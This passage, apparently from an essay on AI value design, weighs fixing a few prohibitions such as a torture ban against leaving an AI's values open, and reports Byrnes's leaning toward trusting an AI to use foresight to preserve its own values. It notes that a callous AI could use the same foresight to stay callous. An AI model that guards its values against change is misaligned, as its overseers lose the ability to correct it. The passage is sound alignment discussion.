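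One compromise is to fix a few prohibitions and leave everything else open. That seems better than fixing everything, but even a ban on torture needs somebody to interpret it. If engineers learn to run detailed simulations of people, the AI will have to decide whether anything done to a simulated person counts as torture, and those who wrote the ban may never have considered the question.

As with the related dilemma about labelling harm, Byrnes dislikes both options. He describes rejecting one plan because it fixes too much, then rejecting another because it fixes too little. If he has to choose, he mostly favours leaving values open, since human societies already live that way. He would trust the AI to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it.

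That trust makes sense only if the AI starts with values worth preserving. An AI as callous as the swindler could use the same foresight to stay callous, so its designers would have to give it some concern for others before they left it to reflect.
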